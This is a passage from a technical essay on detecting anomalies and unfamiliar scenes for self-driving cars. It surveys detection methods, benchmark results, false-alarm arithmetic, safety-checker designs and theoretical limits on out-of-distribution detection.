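Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training example. Using the fifth or tenth closest instead of the closest keeps one mislabelled or unusual example from making an odd input look normal. A simpler check records the range of values that each part of a layer produces on normal data and raises an alarm if a new value falls outside that range.

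Searching through millions of training examples for every camera frame would take too long. PixOOD, a method for finding unknown objects in images, compares each patch with 1,000 typical examples per class, called prototypes. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe its steps:

1. A pretrained network divides the image into patches, 14 pixels square in one version, and turns each into a feature vector.
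2. For each of 19 known classes, such as road or car, the program calculates a logit for the patch and its distance from the nearest prototype.
3. It works out how much likelier this pair of numbers is for a real member of the class than for something else.
4. It looks up F, the share of real training patches of that class that scored no better.

The anomaly score is one minus the highest F for any class. Suppose a plank lies on the road, and only 2 percent of real road patches fit the road class as poorly as the plank does. If the plank fits every other class even worse, its highest F is 0.02 and its anomaly score is 0.98.

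Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, replace distance with probability density. They train networks called normalizing flows to estimate how densely the training examples of each class fill each region of the feature space:

p(z) = p(z | road) × P(road) + p(z | car) × P(car) + …

A low p(z) means the patch is unusual for every known class. A separate model, SAM3, outlines whole objects, and the program averages the scores within each outline. It then cancels the score of anything that SAM3 labels as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. In one example, this removes a false alarm caused by a drawing on the road. The same step would cancel an alarm about a flooded street if SAM3 labelled the water as road.

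Distance and density methods are good at finding lost cargo and animals, but they can miss Koopman's damp road. They can also miss the road worker's stop sign if they score each patch separately.

### Errors in reconstruction and prediction

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. If it has practised only on normal streets, it should rebuild a normal street well and an unfamiliar object badly. For each pixel, the simplest error is the average difference in red, green and blue:

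s = (|r − r′| + |g − g′| + |b − b′|) / 3

where r′, g′ and b′ are the rebuilt colours. Suppose a cardboard box has the colour (160, 120, 90) and the autoencoder fills the space with grey road at (100, 100, 100). The differences are 60, 20 and 10, so the score is 30.

Detecting anomalies by an autoencoder's reconstruction error requires no labels, which suits companies with huge stores of unlabelled driving data. But Rahmani and colleagues object that the method assumes, without proof, that anomalies produce larger errors. A flexible autoencoder might reconstruct an anomaly such as a box accurately, and complicated but normal textures such as leaves can produce large errors.

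Bogdoll uses a world model, a network that learns how a scene changes as the car moves. It takes in camera images, lidar readings, the planned route and the car's own actions, then reconstructs the present frame and predicts future ones. The detector compares the camera image with the reconstruction in several ways. One is perceptual difference, which compares features from a pretrained network instead of raw colours, so a slight change in brightness counts for less than a missing object.

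The detector can also compare earlier predictions of the present moment with the current reconstruction. This is better for detecting strange behaviour than examining single images. A car that brakes hard on an empty road looks normal in each frame, but its position soon differs from the prediction. But some events are hard to predict even in ordinary traffic. A pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and a prediction error alone cannot distinguish an abnormal choice from a normal one that the model did not predict.

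### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on the training data, so they should agree on similar inputs. Their answers may diverge on unfamiliar inputs, because training did not push them towards the same answers there.

A common way to measure this uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero for a certain answer and grows as the probabilities spread out. The disagreement is

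D = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of the networks' entropies

Suppose one network gives an object a 98 percent probability of being a car, and another gives it a 98 percent probability of being a pedestrian, with 1 percent for each remaining class. Each prediction is confident, with an entropy of 0.11. Their average is 49.5, 49.5 and 1 percent, which has an entropy of 0.74, so D is 0.74 − 0.11 = 0.63. If both networks had instead given 50, 49 and 1 percent, D would be zero. Both outputs would indicate an ambiguous object, and more training data might not help.

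D therefore helps separate ignorance from unavoidable uncertainty. It reveals some of the confident mistakes that can't be seen from a single probability, but running five networks takes about five times as much computing. Monte Carlo dropout is a less demanding version that runs one network several times with random parts switched off, though this is still slower than running it once.

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If all five classify the cow as a car, D stays near zero. Bogdoll instead compares two lidar models trained in different ways, which should make shared mistakes less likely.

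### Asking whether a scene makes sense

None of the scores above would reliably catch a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights, because the lorry and the lights are both familiar. Understanding why the car should ignore the lights requires general knowledge about how they get from a factory to a junction. Rahmani and colleagues describe a method by Elhafsi and colleagues that converts a robot's observations into text and uses a language model to look for such problems.

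Newer methods give the images directly to a vision-language model. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that just asking the model whether anything is wrong is unreliable, and introduces a more structured method called SAVANT. The model first describes four parts of the scene separately: the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment. It then judges the image together with those descriptions. For Koopman's road worker, the first step might list a stop sign under infrastructure and a person gripping its pole under movable objects. The second step could then connect the two.

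*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a monitor that runs alongside the driving software. A vision-language model turns the last few frames into a description of objects, road users and signals, and the monitor compares this with what is expected at that location. For example, it checks that there are no unexpected objects where the car can drive and that the traffic lights match the layout of the junction.

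A car can handle a strange scene correctly or behave badly in one that looks ordinary, so *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) tests the car's action instead of how strange the scene is. A vision-language model receives video that stops before the outcome and outputs what the car should do. A fixed rule then compares that output with the car's actual movement. If the model outputs "stop" for a school bus and the car keeps going, the monitor raises an alarm.

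This approach is the closest match for the failures that got Waymo into trouble in 2026, such as those involving police hand signals. However, the monitor works by comparing the car's movement with the right one, so it can detect a mistake only after the car has begun to make it. It also needs a vision-language model that can identify the right action, which is already much of the problem of driving.

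### Tests with unknown obstacles

Most public benchmarks for unknown obstacles require a detector to score every pixel of an image, or every point of a lidar scan. Researchers usually report three measures:

- **False alarms at 95 percent detection (FPR95).** The tester lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95 percent of the anomalous pixels, then counts the share of normal pixels that it also flags. Lower is better.
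- **Average precision.** Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous. The measure averages it as the threshold falls and the detector catches more anomalies. The best score is 100.
- **AUROC.** This is the chance that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50 percent.

A detector with a low FPR95 can still produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. The evaluation scans of the lidar benchmark Spotting the Unexpected contain 193.9 million points, of which 87,499 are anomalous, according to *ReinSeg* (2026). At the threshold that catches 95 percent of anomalous points, a detector with an FPR95 of 1 percent would flag about 83,000 anomalous points and 1.9 million normal ones. *ReinSeg* therefore relies mainly on average precision.

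Benchmarks also differ in where their anomalies come from. These are some of the main ones, with sizes mostly from Bogdoll:

| Benchmark | How researchers built it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Recorded roads with obstacles on them | 2,104 images |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Adapted images from Lost and Found | 375 images |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted objects into street photographs | 1,030 images |
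| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Collected photographs from the web | 110 images |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Recorded small obstacles on roads | 412 images |
| Spotting the Unexpected | Labelled unusual objects in lidar recordings | 1,960 scans for evaluation |
| AnoVox | Simulated drives past 178 kinds of anomaly | 245,600 frames |

Pasting strange objects into images is easy, but a detector may learn to recognise the edges of the pasted patch instead of the object. Photographs from the web look natural, but they may come from places and cameras unlike those in the training data. Simulation gives full control over what appears in the detector's training data, but the images are less realistic.

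Scores on the older benchmarks have risen quickly. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) used knowledge from a vision-language model to raise the average precision of an earlier method, Mask2Anomaly, from 46.0 to 69.5. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached 75.0 with text prompts for out-of-distribution objects, while Maskomaly, the method it builds on, had scored below 25. On the web photographs of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the newer method had an average precision of 92.8 and an FPR95 of 2.9 percent, but Maskomaly was already about as good there. Delić and colleagues report the best results so far on the obstacle track and on a related benchmark that requires a detector to separate individual objects.

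How much these figures mean for a car depends on what the test leaves out. Standard protocols ignore everything outside the road and sidewalk. De Martino and colleagues tested PixOOD on Lost and Found with this rule and then on the full image:

| Area scored | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Road and sidewalk | 87.5 | 1.8 percent |
| Full image | 0.2 | 70.5 percent |

On the full image, the threshold that catches 95 percent of the obstacle pixels also flags most of the normal pixels. A car could use its map to discard alarms away from the road, so the first row is a fair test of detecting a box in the lane. It is a poor test of detecting a strange object beside the road that is about to enter it.

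Many test images also show an almost empty road with one unusual object on it. Bogdoll points out that a detector can do well on these images by treating anything on the road as an anomaly, which would not work in traffic. The best methods often also train on examples of anomalies, a technique called outlier exposure. This improves scores but may teach the detector to find anomalies similar to the examples rather than new kinds.

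AnoVox avoids both problems. Its scenes have normal traffic, its training data contains no anomalies, and many of its frames show nothing unusual. Bogdoll tested two leading methods on it without outlier exposure. Rejected by All, which uses camera images, had an average precision of 0.7, and REAL, which uses lidar, had 0.14. Both had an FPR95 of 100 percent, so neither could catch 95 percent of the anomalies without flagging everything else. REAL's AUROC of 43 percent was worse than guessing.

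Part of this collapse comes from the scoring method. Bogdoll converted the results to a grid of half-metre cubes to compare camera and lidar methods, which made anomalies an even smaller share of the total. Both methods did better on the original sensor data. Still, the results suggest that simple scenes and training with anomalies contribute a good deal to the high scores elsewhere.

Bogdoll's own world-model detector did better than an older reconstruction method, MNAD, on 16 simulated drives. These scores are for pixels, so they don't compare directly with the figures for cubes:

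| Method | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MNAD | 6.4 | 90 percent |
| World model, perceptual difference | 10.9 | 33 percent |
| The same, averaged over automatically outlined objects | 18.9 | 57 percent |
| The same, averaged over perfectly outlined objects | 29.9 | 17 percent |

Automatic outlines raised average precision but produced many more false alarms at 95 percent detection. A bad outline can include both an obstacle and the road around it, so both get the same score. Perfect outlines improved both measures, so better segmentation should help. Comparing successive predictions was little better than guessing at finding these stationary objects, with an AUROC of 53 percent.

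Lidar detectors have also improved. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a method that detects armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats in real scans. Two older scoring methods, including Rejected by All, also flagged ordinary tree trunks in forests. The new method mostly avoided these false alarms, which would make a detector impractical on country roads.

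### Tests with strange scenes and behaviour

Benchmarks for strange scenes are newer and smaller. Adejumo and colleagues listed 112 pairs of scenarios, 42 of them based on documented incidents, and generated video clips from scenarios of this kind. Each pair can show the same scene driven correctly and incorrectly, so a monitor can't succeed just by detecting that the scene looks odd.

They tested their two-step monitor on 235 clips and compared it with a model that judged the video in one step. The published rates correspond to these counts:

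| Monitor | Bad driving caught | False alarms on good driving |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 59 of 110 clips | 9 of 125 clips |
| Two steps | 85 of 110 clips | 15 of 125 clips |

The monitor caught 26 more failures when it was asked for the right action first, but it also raised six more false alarms. This was an improvement, though the monitor still missed nearly a quarter of the bad driving. The clips came from only 15 families of scenario, and generated video may leave out the clutter and poor visibility that make real scenes hard to interpret.

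*SENSE-VAD* (2026) focuses on socially strange behaviour by other road users. It asks a vision-language model four kinds of question about a scene: which objects matter, what each person or vehicle will do next, what the car should do, and whether anything is dangerous or unusual. The answers can show whether a model failed to detect a person or detected the person but missed the significance. The researchers suspect that the models represent such scenes badly, in which case rewording the questions would not fix the problem.

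Bogdoll adapted a surveillance-camera method to detect a relatively simple behaviour, sudden braking by the car ahead, which was absent from the method's training data. The method reconstructs the motion of each detected vehicle and uses it to predict what the vehicle will look like in the next frame. Its false-positive rate at a 95 percent true-positive rate (FPR95) was 2.6 percent across all the simulated drives. But it scores only the areas inside boxes around detected vehicles and gives every other pixel a score of zero, which keeps false alarms low almost automatically. It also can't detect unusual behaviour by a vehicle that the object detector misses.

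### Answers in a fraction of a second

In its original form, a small version of PixOOD took 235 milliseconds to process an image on the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer designed for vehicles and robots. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour moves about three metres in that time. De Martino and colleagues wanted to process 25 images a second, or 40 milliseconds each.

Most of the delay came from the scoring step, which ran on the general-purpose processor while the rest ran on the graphics chip. The researchers moved it to the graphics chip, which cut the time to 62 milliseconds. They then calculated the scores in advance for a grid of possible values and compiled the whole program for the chip. The Jetson then processed 75 images a second, or one every 13 milliseconds, in which time the car moves less than 20 centimetres. A desktop graphics card processed 182 images a second.

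These speeds are for images shrunk to 640 pixels wide, whereas the accuracy figures for Lost and Found are for the full width of 2,048 pixels. An obstacle 20 pixels wide in the full image would be about six pixels wide in the shrunken image, less than half the width of a patch. The fastest setting may therefore miss the small obstacles that the method detected to get its high score.

Vision-language models do far more calculation per answer than the fast detectors. If one took a second to answer, a car at 30 miles an hour would travel 13 metres in that time, which is too far if a child has run into the road. But a closed lane or a flooded street can be visible from much further away. At 100 metres, the car would have about seven seconds before reaching it, so a slow monitor could still give a useful warning about the kinds of scene that the fast detectors tend to miss.

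## What an anomaly alarm is worth on the road

A detector can catch nearly every anomaly and still give mostly false alarms, because ordinary driving is so much more common than anomalies. Detection can therefore close the gap left by maps and remote helpers only if its alarms are right often enough and the car can respond in a way that is safer than driving on.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of anomalies and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary scenes. If anomalies fill a share p of the driving, the share of alarms that are right is

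0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p))

| Anomalies' share of driving | Alarms that are right | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 83 percent | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 percent | about 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 percent | about 1,050 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. For half of its alarms in the last row to be right, it could flag only about one ordinary scene in 100,000, which is a thousandth of its actual rate.

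If the detector judges each ten seconds of driving once, a 15-minute trip would include about 0.9 false alarms on average. If anomalies make up one-thousandth of driving time, a passenger would encounter one about every 11 trips. A car that stopped for every alarm would stop needlessly on most trips.

If the cars asked for remote help instead, 1,000 of them would send about 3,600 false requests an hour and 340 real ones. At 30 seconds each, these requests would keep about 33 helpers busy, 30 of them with false alarms. After dismissing ten harmless scenes, a helper may dismiss the eleventh too quickly.

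*DriveOSS* (2026), a lidar benchmark, also reports the false-alarm measure FPR95, which does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how rare anomalies are.

At the same error rates, an alarm is less likely to be right when danger is rarer. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested RiskMonitor, a program that uses the internal signals and forecasts of a driving model, in this case UniAD, to estimate whether its planned path will lead to a collision. A collision here includes passing within a metre of another road user. At the setting that caught half of the collisions, 95 percent of alarms were right in a simulator where half of the plans were dangerous. On real recordings, where 8 percent of plans were dangerous, 63 percent of alarms were right. If one plan in 1,000 were dangerous and the error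 rates stayed the same, about 2 percent of alarms would be right.

Xiong and colleagues also counted each run of consecutive alarms as one event, which is closer to what a passenger would notice. Across four driving models, an alarm limited to one false alert every two minutes missed about half of the dangerous episodes. An alarm that caught 71 to 84 percent of them gave a false alert every 30 seconds. Passengers might accept one an hour, but the researchers had only 50 minutes of test recordings, which is too short to measure such a low rate. The models also produced dangerous plans every 26 to 45 seconds, so they drove much worse than a working robotaxi.

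### Slowing down, stopping and asking for help

As with alarms about outdated maps, an alarm that is right 9 percent of the time can still be worth acting on if the response causes little enough disruption. Slowing from 30 to 20 miles an hour for ten seconds delays a passenger by about three seconds. It also halves the stopping distance, from about 22 metres to 11, if the car takes half a second to react and then brakes fairly hard. Even with 1,050 false alarms for every true one, the delay is about an hour for each real anomaly detected.

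The car can also keep a greater distance from unknown objects. Bogdoll mentions this response, as well as stopping to request remote assistance. Gentle responses suit doubtful alarms because they do little harm if the alarm is false, although a car that brakes for no obvious reason can still be hit from behind.

A late alarm leaves the car fewer possible responses. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a monitor must trigger a response before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and braking. With the same reaction time and braking, a car travelling at 65 miles an hour needs about 85 metres to stop. If the alarm came when cones were 60 metres ahead, the car could not stop before reaching them, but it could still lose much of its speed.

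A more sensitive detector prevents some crashes by shutting the car down, but a shutdown can be dangerous too. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite at least 55 reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews in San Francisco, a count that later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person, but they delayed and distracted crews. In many cases, the car had stopped because it could not handle the situation safely.

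Koopman and Widen argue that existing definitions of safety fit such cases badly. ISO 26262, a leading safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A robotaxi that stops as designed and blocks a fire engine has not malfunctioned in this sense. If a company counts only crashes, making the detector more sensitive will usually look like an improvement, even when the extra stops do more harm than the crashes they prevent.

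Pulling over isn't always safe either. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian did so while pulling over, after losing track of her. A car needs accurate information about its surroundings to choose a safe response, and an anomaly alarm means that information may be wrong.

### A simple checker around a complex driver

One way to build a response into the car is to split its software into what Koopman calls a "doer" and a "checker". The doer drives and may use machine learning that nobody can fully verify. The checker is a much simpler conventional program, built to a higher safety standard, and is entirely responsible for safety. It enforces a safety envelope, a set of conditions known to be safe, and triggers a safety response if the vehicle leaves it. Engineers can make the envelope smaller than necessary, which keeps the checker simple but rules out some safe driving.

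A basic envelope could require the car to be able to stop within the clear road ahead:

v·t + v² / (2b) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time, b the braking rate and d the clear distance. If t is half a second, b is 6 metres per second squared and d is 40 metres, the car may drive at up to 43 miles an hour. An anomaly alarm could make the checker count only half of that distance as clear, which would lower the limit to 29 miles an hour. The doer could then keep driving, but more cautiously.

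The weakness is d, which the checker has to get from another source. If the perception software mistakes floodwater for dry road, the checker will approve a speed that suits dry road. Koopman's 2018 slides recommend conventional testing for a vehicle's control software and a checker for its planning software, but show only question marks for perception based on machine learning.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to protect perception with layers of backup. Several different AI models process the sensor data, and a monitor excludes any whose output differs too much from the rest. A second monitor checks for objects unlike the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to a simpler program that groups lidar points and fits basic shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. If that isn't enough,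 the car can make an emergency stop or hand control to a remote operator.

The researchers put both monitors on a test vehicle. The simpler program could well keep the car from hitting a strange object that its AI models misclassify. It would be little help with a police officer's signal, because it represents the officer only as a cylinder.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that runtime filters and fallback policies can hide a planner's weaknesses and may cause deadlock or abrupt behaviour.

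### Planners that act on warnings

Xiong and colleagues connected RiskMonitor to the brakes of a simulated car driven by UniAD. When the estimated risk passed a threshold, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there. The collision rate fell from 63.9 to 23.7 percent.

The monitor worked best with stationary obstacles, where the collision rate fell from 36.6 to 0.6 percent. With vehicles approaching head-on, it fell only from 85.2 to 55.6 percent, perhaps because braking can't get a car out of the way. A simple rule, which braked when UniAD's own forecasts showed another road user overlapping the car's path, achieved about three-quarters of the total improvement.

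Every scenario in this test was dangerous, so the results didn't show the downside of stopping unnecessarily. *AutoAgent0* (2026) measures both that downside and the safety benefit. It adds safety software in stages to an existing driving model, SparseDriveV2, and tests it on simulated routes from Fail2Drive, a benchmark that pairs familiar situations with unusual versions of them.

| Software | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
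|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 0.445 | 63.4 percent |
| With a checker that rejects unsafe paths | 0.095 | 60.0 percent |
| With corrected information about the scene as well | 0.050 | 74.0 percent |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4 percent |

The checker prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded, because the car's only possible response to a rejected path was to brake. Correcting missed and imaginary objects improved both figures. Adding recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or going round an obstacle, then got more cars to their destinations but nearly tripled the collisions. A car trying to pass an obstacle has more chances to hit something than one waiting behind it.

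The full system still triggered a recovery about 20 times per kilometre, though on routes chosen to be difficult. Claude Opus 5, the AI model that selected the manoeuvres in the main tests, took nearly five seconds on average to reply. A car at 30 miles an hour covers more than 60 metres in that time, so such a model is better suited to freeing a stationary car than to avoiding a crash.

In the test closest to an anomaly alarm, the car slowed down when the driving model was uncertain, meaning that it rated no possible path clearly above the others. This cut the success rate from 63.8 to 46.3 percent over 160 routes, and from 52.5 to 32.5 percent on the unusual half of them. The researchers built this monitor to compare with their own system, so a better version might do less damage.

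In one run, the uncertainty monitor also failed to prevent a collision with a pedestrian. It acted only if a warning lasted for three consecutive updates, and this warning was too brief. Requiring three updates is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. If 1 percent of updates were wrong at random, three in a row would all be wrong only one time in a million. But real errors tend to persist from one update to the next, so false alarms would be more common than that, and the rule may also miss correct warnings that are brief.

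### Failures in scenes that look normal

The strongest objection to premise 5 is that many failures happen in scenes that look normal, so an anomaly detector would raise no alarm. Waymo's cars made mistakes around school buses and police hand signals, which are ordinary sights. A model can also be wrong without being uncertain. Xiong and colleagues tried to predict UniAD's simulated collisions from how much its planned path varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network, and they did no better than guessing.

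Bogdoll looked for such failures by comparing two models that sorted lidar points into moving and stationary ones. The model under test had learned from human labels, while the second had learned without labels, by predicting how points would shift between one scan and the next. After subtracting the car's own motion, Bogdoll's program grouped the points and classed a group as moving if its median speed was above 1.1 metres a second, a slow walk. Disagreement between the two models can reveal an error without anyone labelling the scans.

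He ran both models on 20,350 scans of ordinary driving in Karlsruhe. The training data came from the same city and the same type of lidar. The models disagreed about roughly 5 percent of the points. When he compared these points with the camera images, he found that the first model had classed a moving cyclist and some walking pedestrians as stationary, and a parked car as moving. It also had repeated trouble at red lights. The second model made mistakes when the car turned or crossed a speed bump, and in rare cases both models were wrong at the same time.

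The 5 percent figure understates the disagreement, because most points belong to buildings, parked cars and other things that obviously aren't moving. Only 0.9 percent of points were classed as moving by every model. Of the points that at least one model classed as moving, the models disagreed about five in six.

Bogdoll concludes that the method found failures most often in seemingly normal situations, but this is partly because nearly all the scans he inspected were normal. In 307 similar scans that other researchers had selected for unusual objects, the models disagreed on 27 percent of the points, almost six times as many. If such scenes made up 5 percent of driving, they would contain about 23 percent of the disputed points. This is only a rough check on premise 1, because disputed points aren't crashes and the selected scans may have had more traffic. It suggests that failures do concentrate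 in unusual scenes, though far less than the slogan's 80 percent.

Disagreement was also a poor guide to where the unusual objects were. Across 1,412 scans with labelled anomalies, only about 13 percent of the disputed points lay on an anomaly, and disagreement missed about three quarters of the anomalous points. A car would therefore need separate detectors for unusual objects and for the model's mistakes.

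Abrecht and colleagues point out that a network may be right about something it has never seen, although frequent unfamiliar inputs make mistakes more likely.

### What a detector cannot learn

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. The network may have discarded whatever makes an object strange, as with the mattress classed as a car. The best way to measure distance between features also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which engineers don't know in advance.

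Other limits apply to every detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no algorithm trained only on familiar data can get as close as desired to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar data. If the same image can come from either source, any fixed answer will sometimes be wrong. Koopman's two nearly identical stop-sign scenes come close to this case.

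Detection can be impossible even when normal and anomalous scenes do not overlap. Suppose no training drive shows steam rising from a manhole. Steam is a normal sight in one city, where the drives missed it by chance, but in another it appears only when a pipe has burst. The training data are identical in both cities, so they produce the same detector, which will be wrong about steam in one of them.

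Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that this kind of problem remains even with no limit on how much familiar data the algorithm can collect before it chooses a rule. They also found that detection is possible under certain conditions, such as when every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the data grow.

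The condition fits Koopman's flooded road better than his damp one. Meeting it can also require an enormous amount of data. If familiar scenes filled a space ten times as wide as τ in every direction, covering it would take very roughly 100 examples in two dimensions but 10^20 in twenty. Real scenes occupy a small part of the possible space, so the number needed in practice should be much lower.

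These theorems rule out guarantees for every possible case, but they don't rule out good performance on actual roads. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have properties that make detection easier. The nearly empty roads in many test images are a likely example.

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different algorithms. A car could run several detectors, but their false alarms would add up. Five independent detectors that each flag 1 percent of ordinary scenes would together flag about 5 percent of them.

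### Using alarms after the drive

Anomaly detection can also help away from the road, by picking out recordings that engineers should study. A false alarm then wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's time instead of stopping a car in traffic.

In the worst row of the table, only 0.1 percent of alarms are right. A million ten-second clips would contain about ten anomalies, and the detector would flag about 10,000 clips, including nine or ten of the anomalies. Reviewers could watch the flagged clips in 28 hours, compared with nearly 2,800 hours for the whole set. The detector would be useless for triggering the brakes, but it could cut the work of finding rare cases by about 99 percent.

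Storage is another reason to keep only some of the data. Aslam and colleagues describe a test vehicle that produces about 33 gigabytes of sensor data per kilometre. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would produce more than 200 million gigabytes. Their system starts recording when either monitor raises a flag, and the engineers can use the recordings to retrain the perception models.

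Slow methods also become practical, because the results aren't needed in real time. A program can run many networks on the same clip, or compare a forecast with what happened next. Bogdoll suggests that his disagreement method could make human review of large datasets feasible, because it sets aside about 95 percent of the data as typical. But that figure is a share of lidar points, and the remaining 5 percent could be spread over most of the scans, so reviewers may have to look at far more than 5 percent of the scans.

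Once engineers find a type of anomaly, they can add it to the training data so that it is no longer an anomaly for the car. Bogdoll did this in simulation with obstacles that blocked a lane. He changed the training reward so that the planner could cross into the opposite lane when traffic rules allowed an exception, and the planner's performance improved significantly.

This is a good reply to the complaint that alarms are mostly false, but it only partly answers the objection about normal-looking failures. A confident mistake that triggers no detector may never reach a reviewer unless something like a crash, a complaint or a call from the fire department draws attention to it. The reply also changes the benefit claimed in premise 5. A review the following week does not help the car that meets the first flood, and if the tail is as long as Koopman fears, many circumstances will not recur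 for years.
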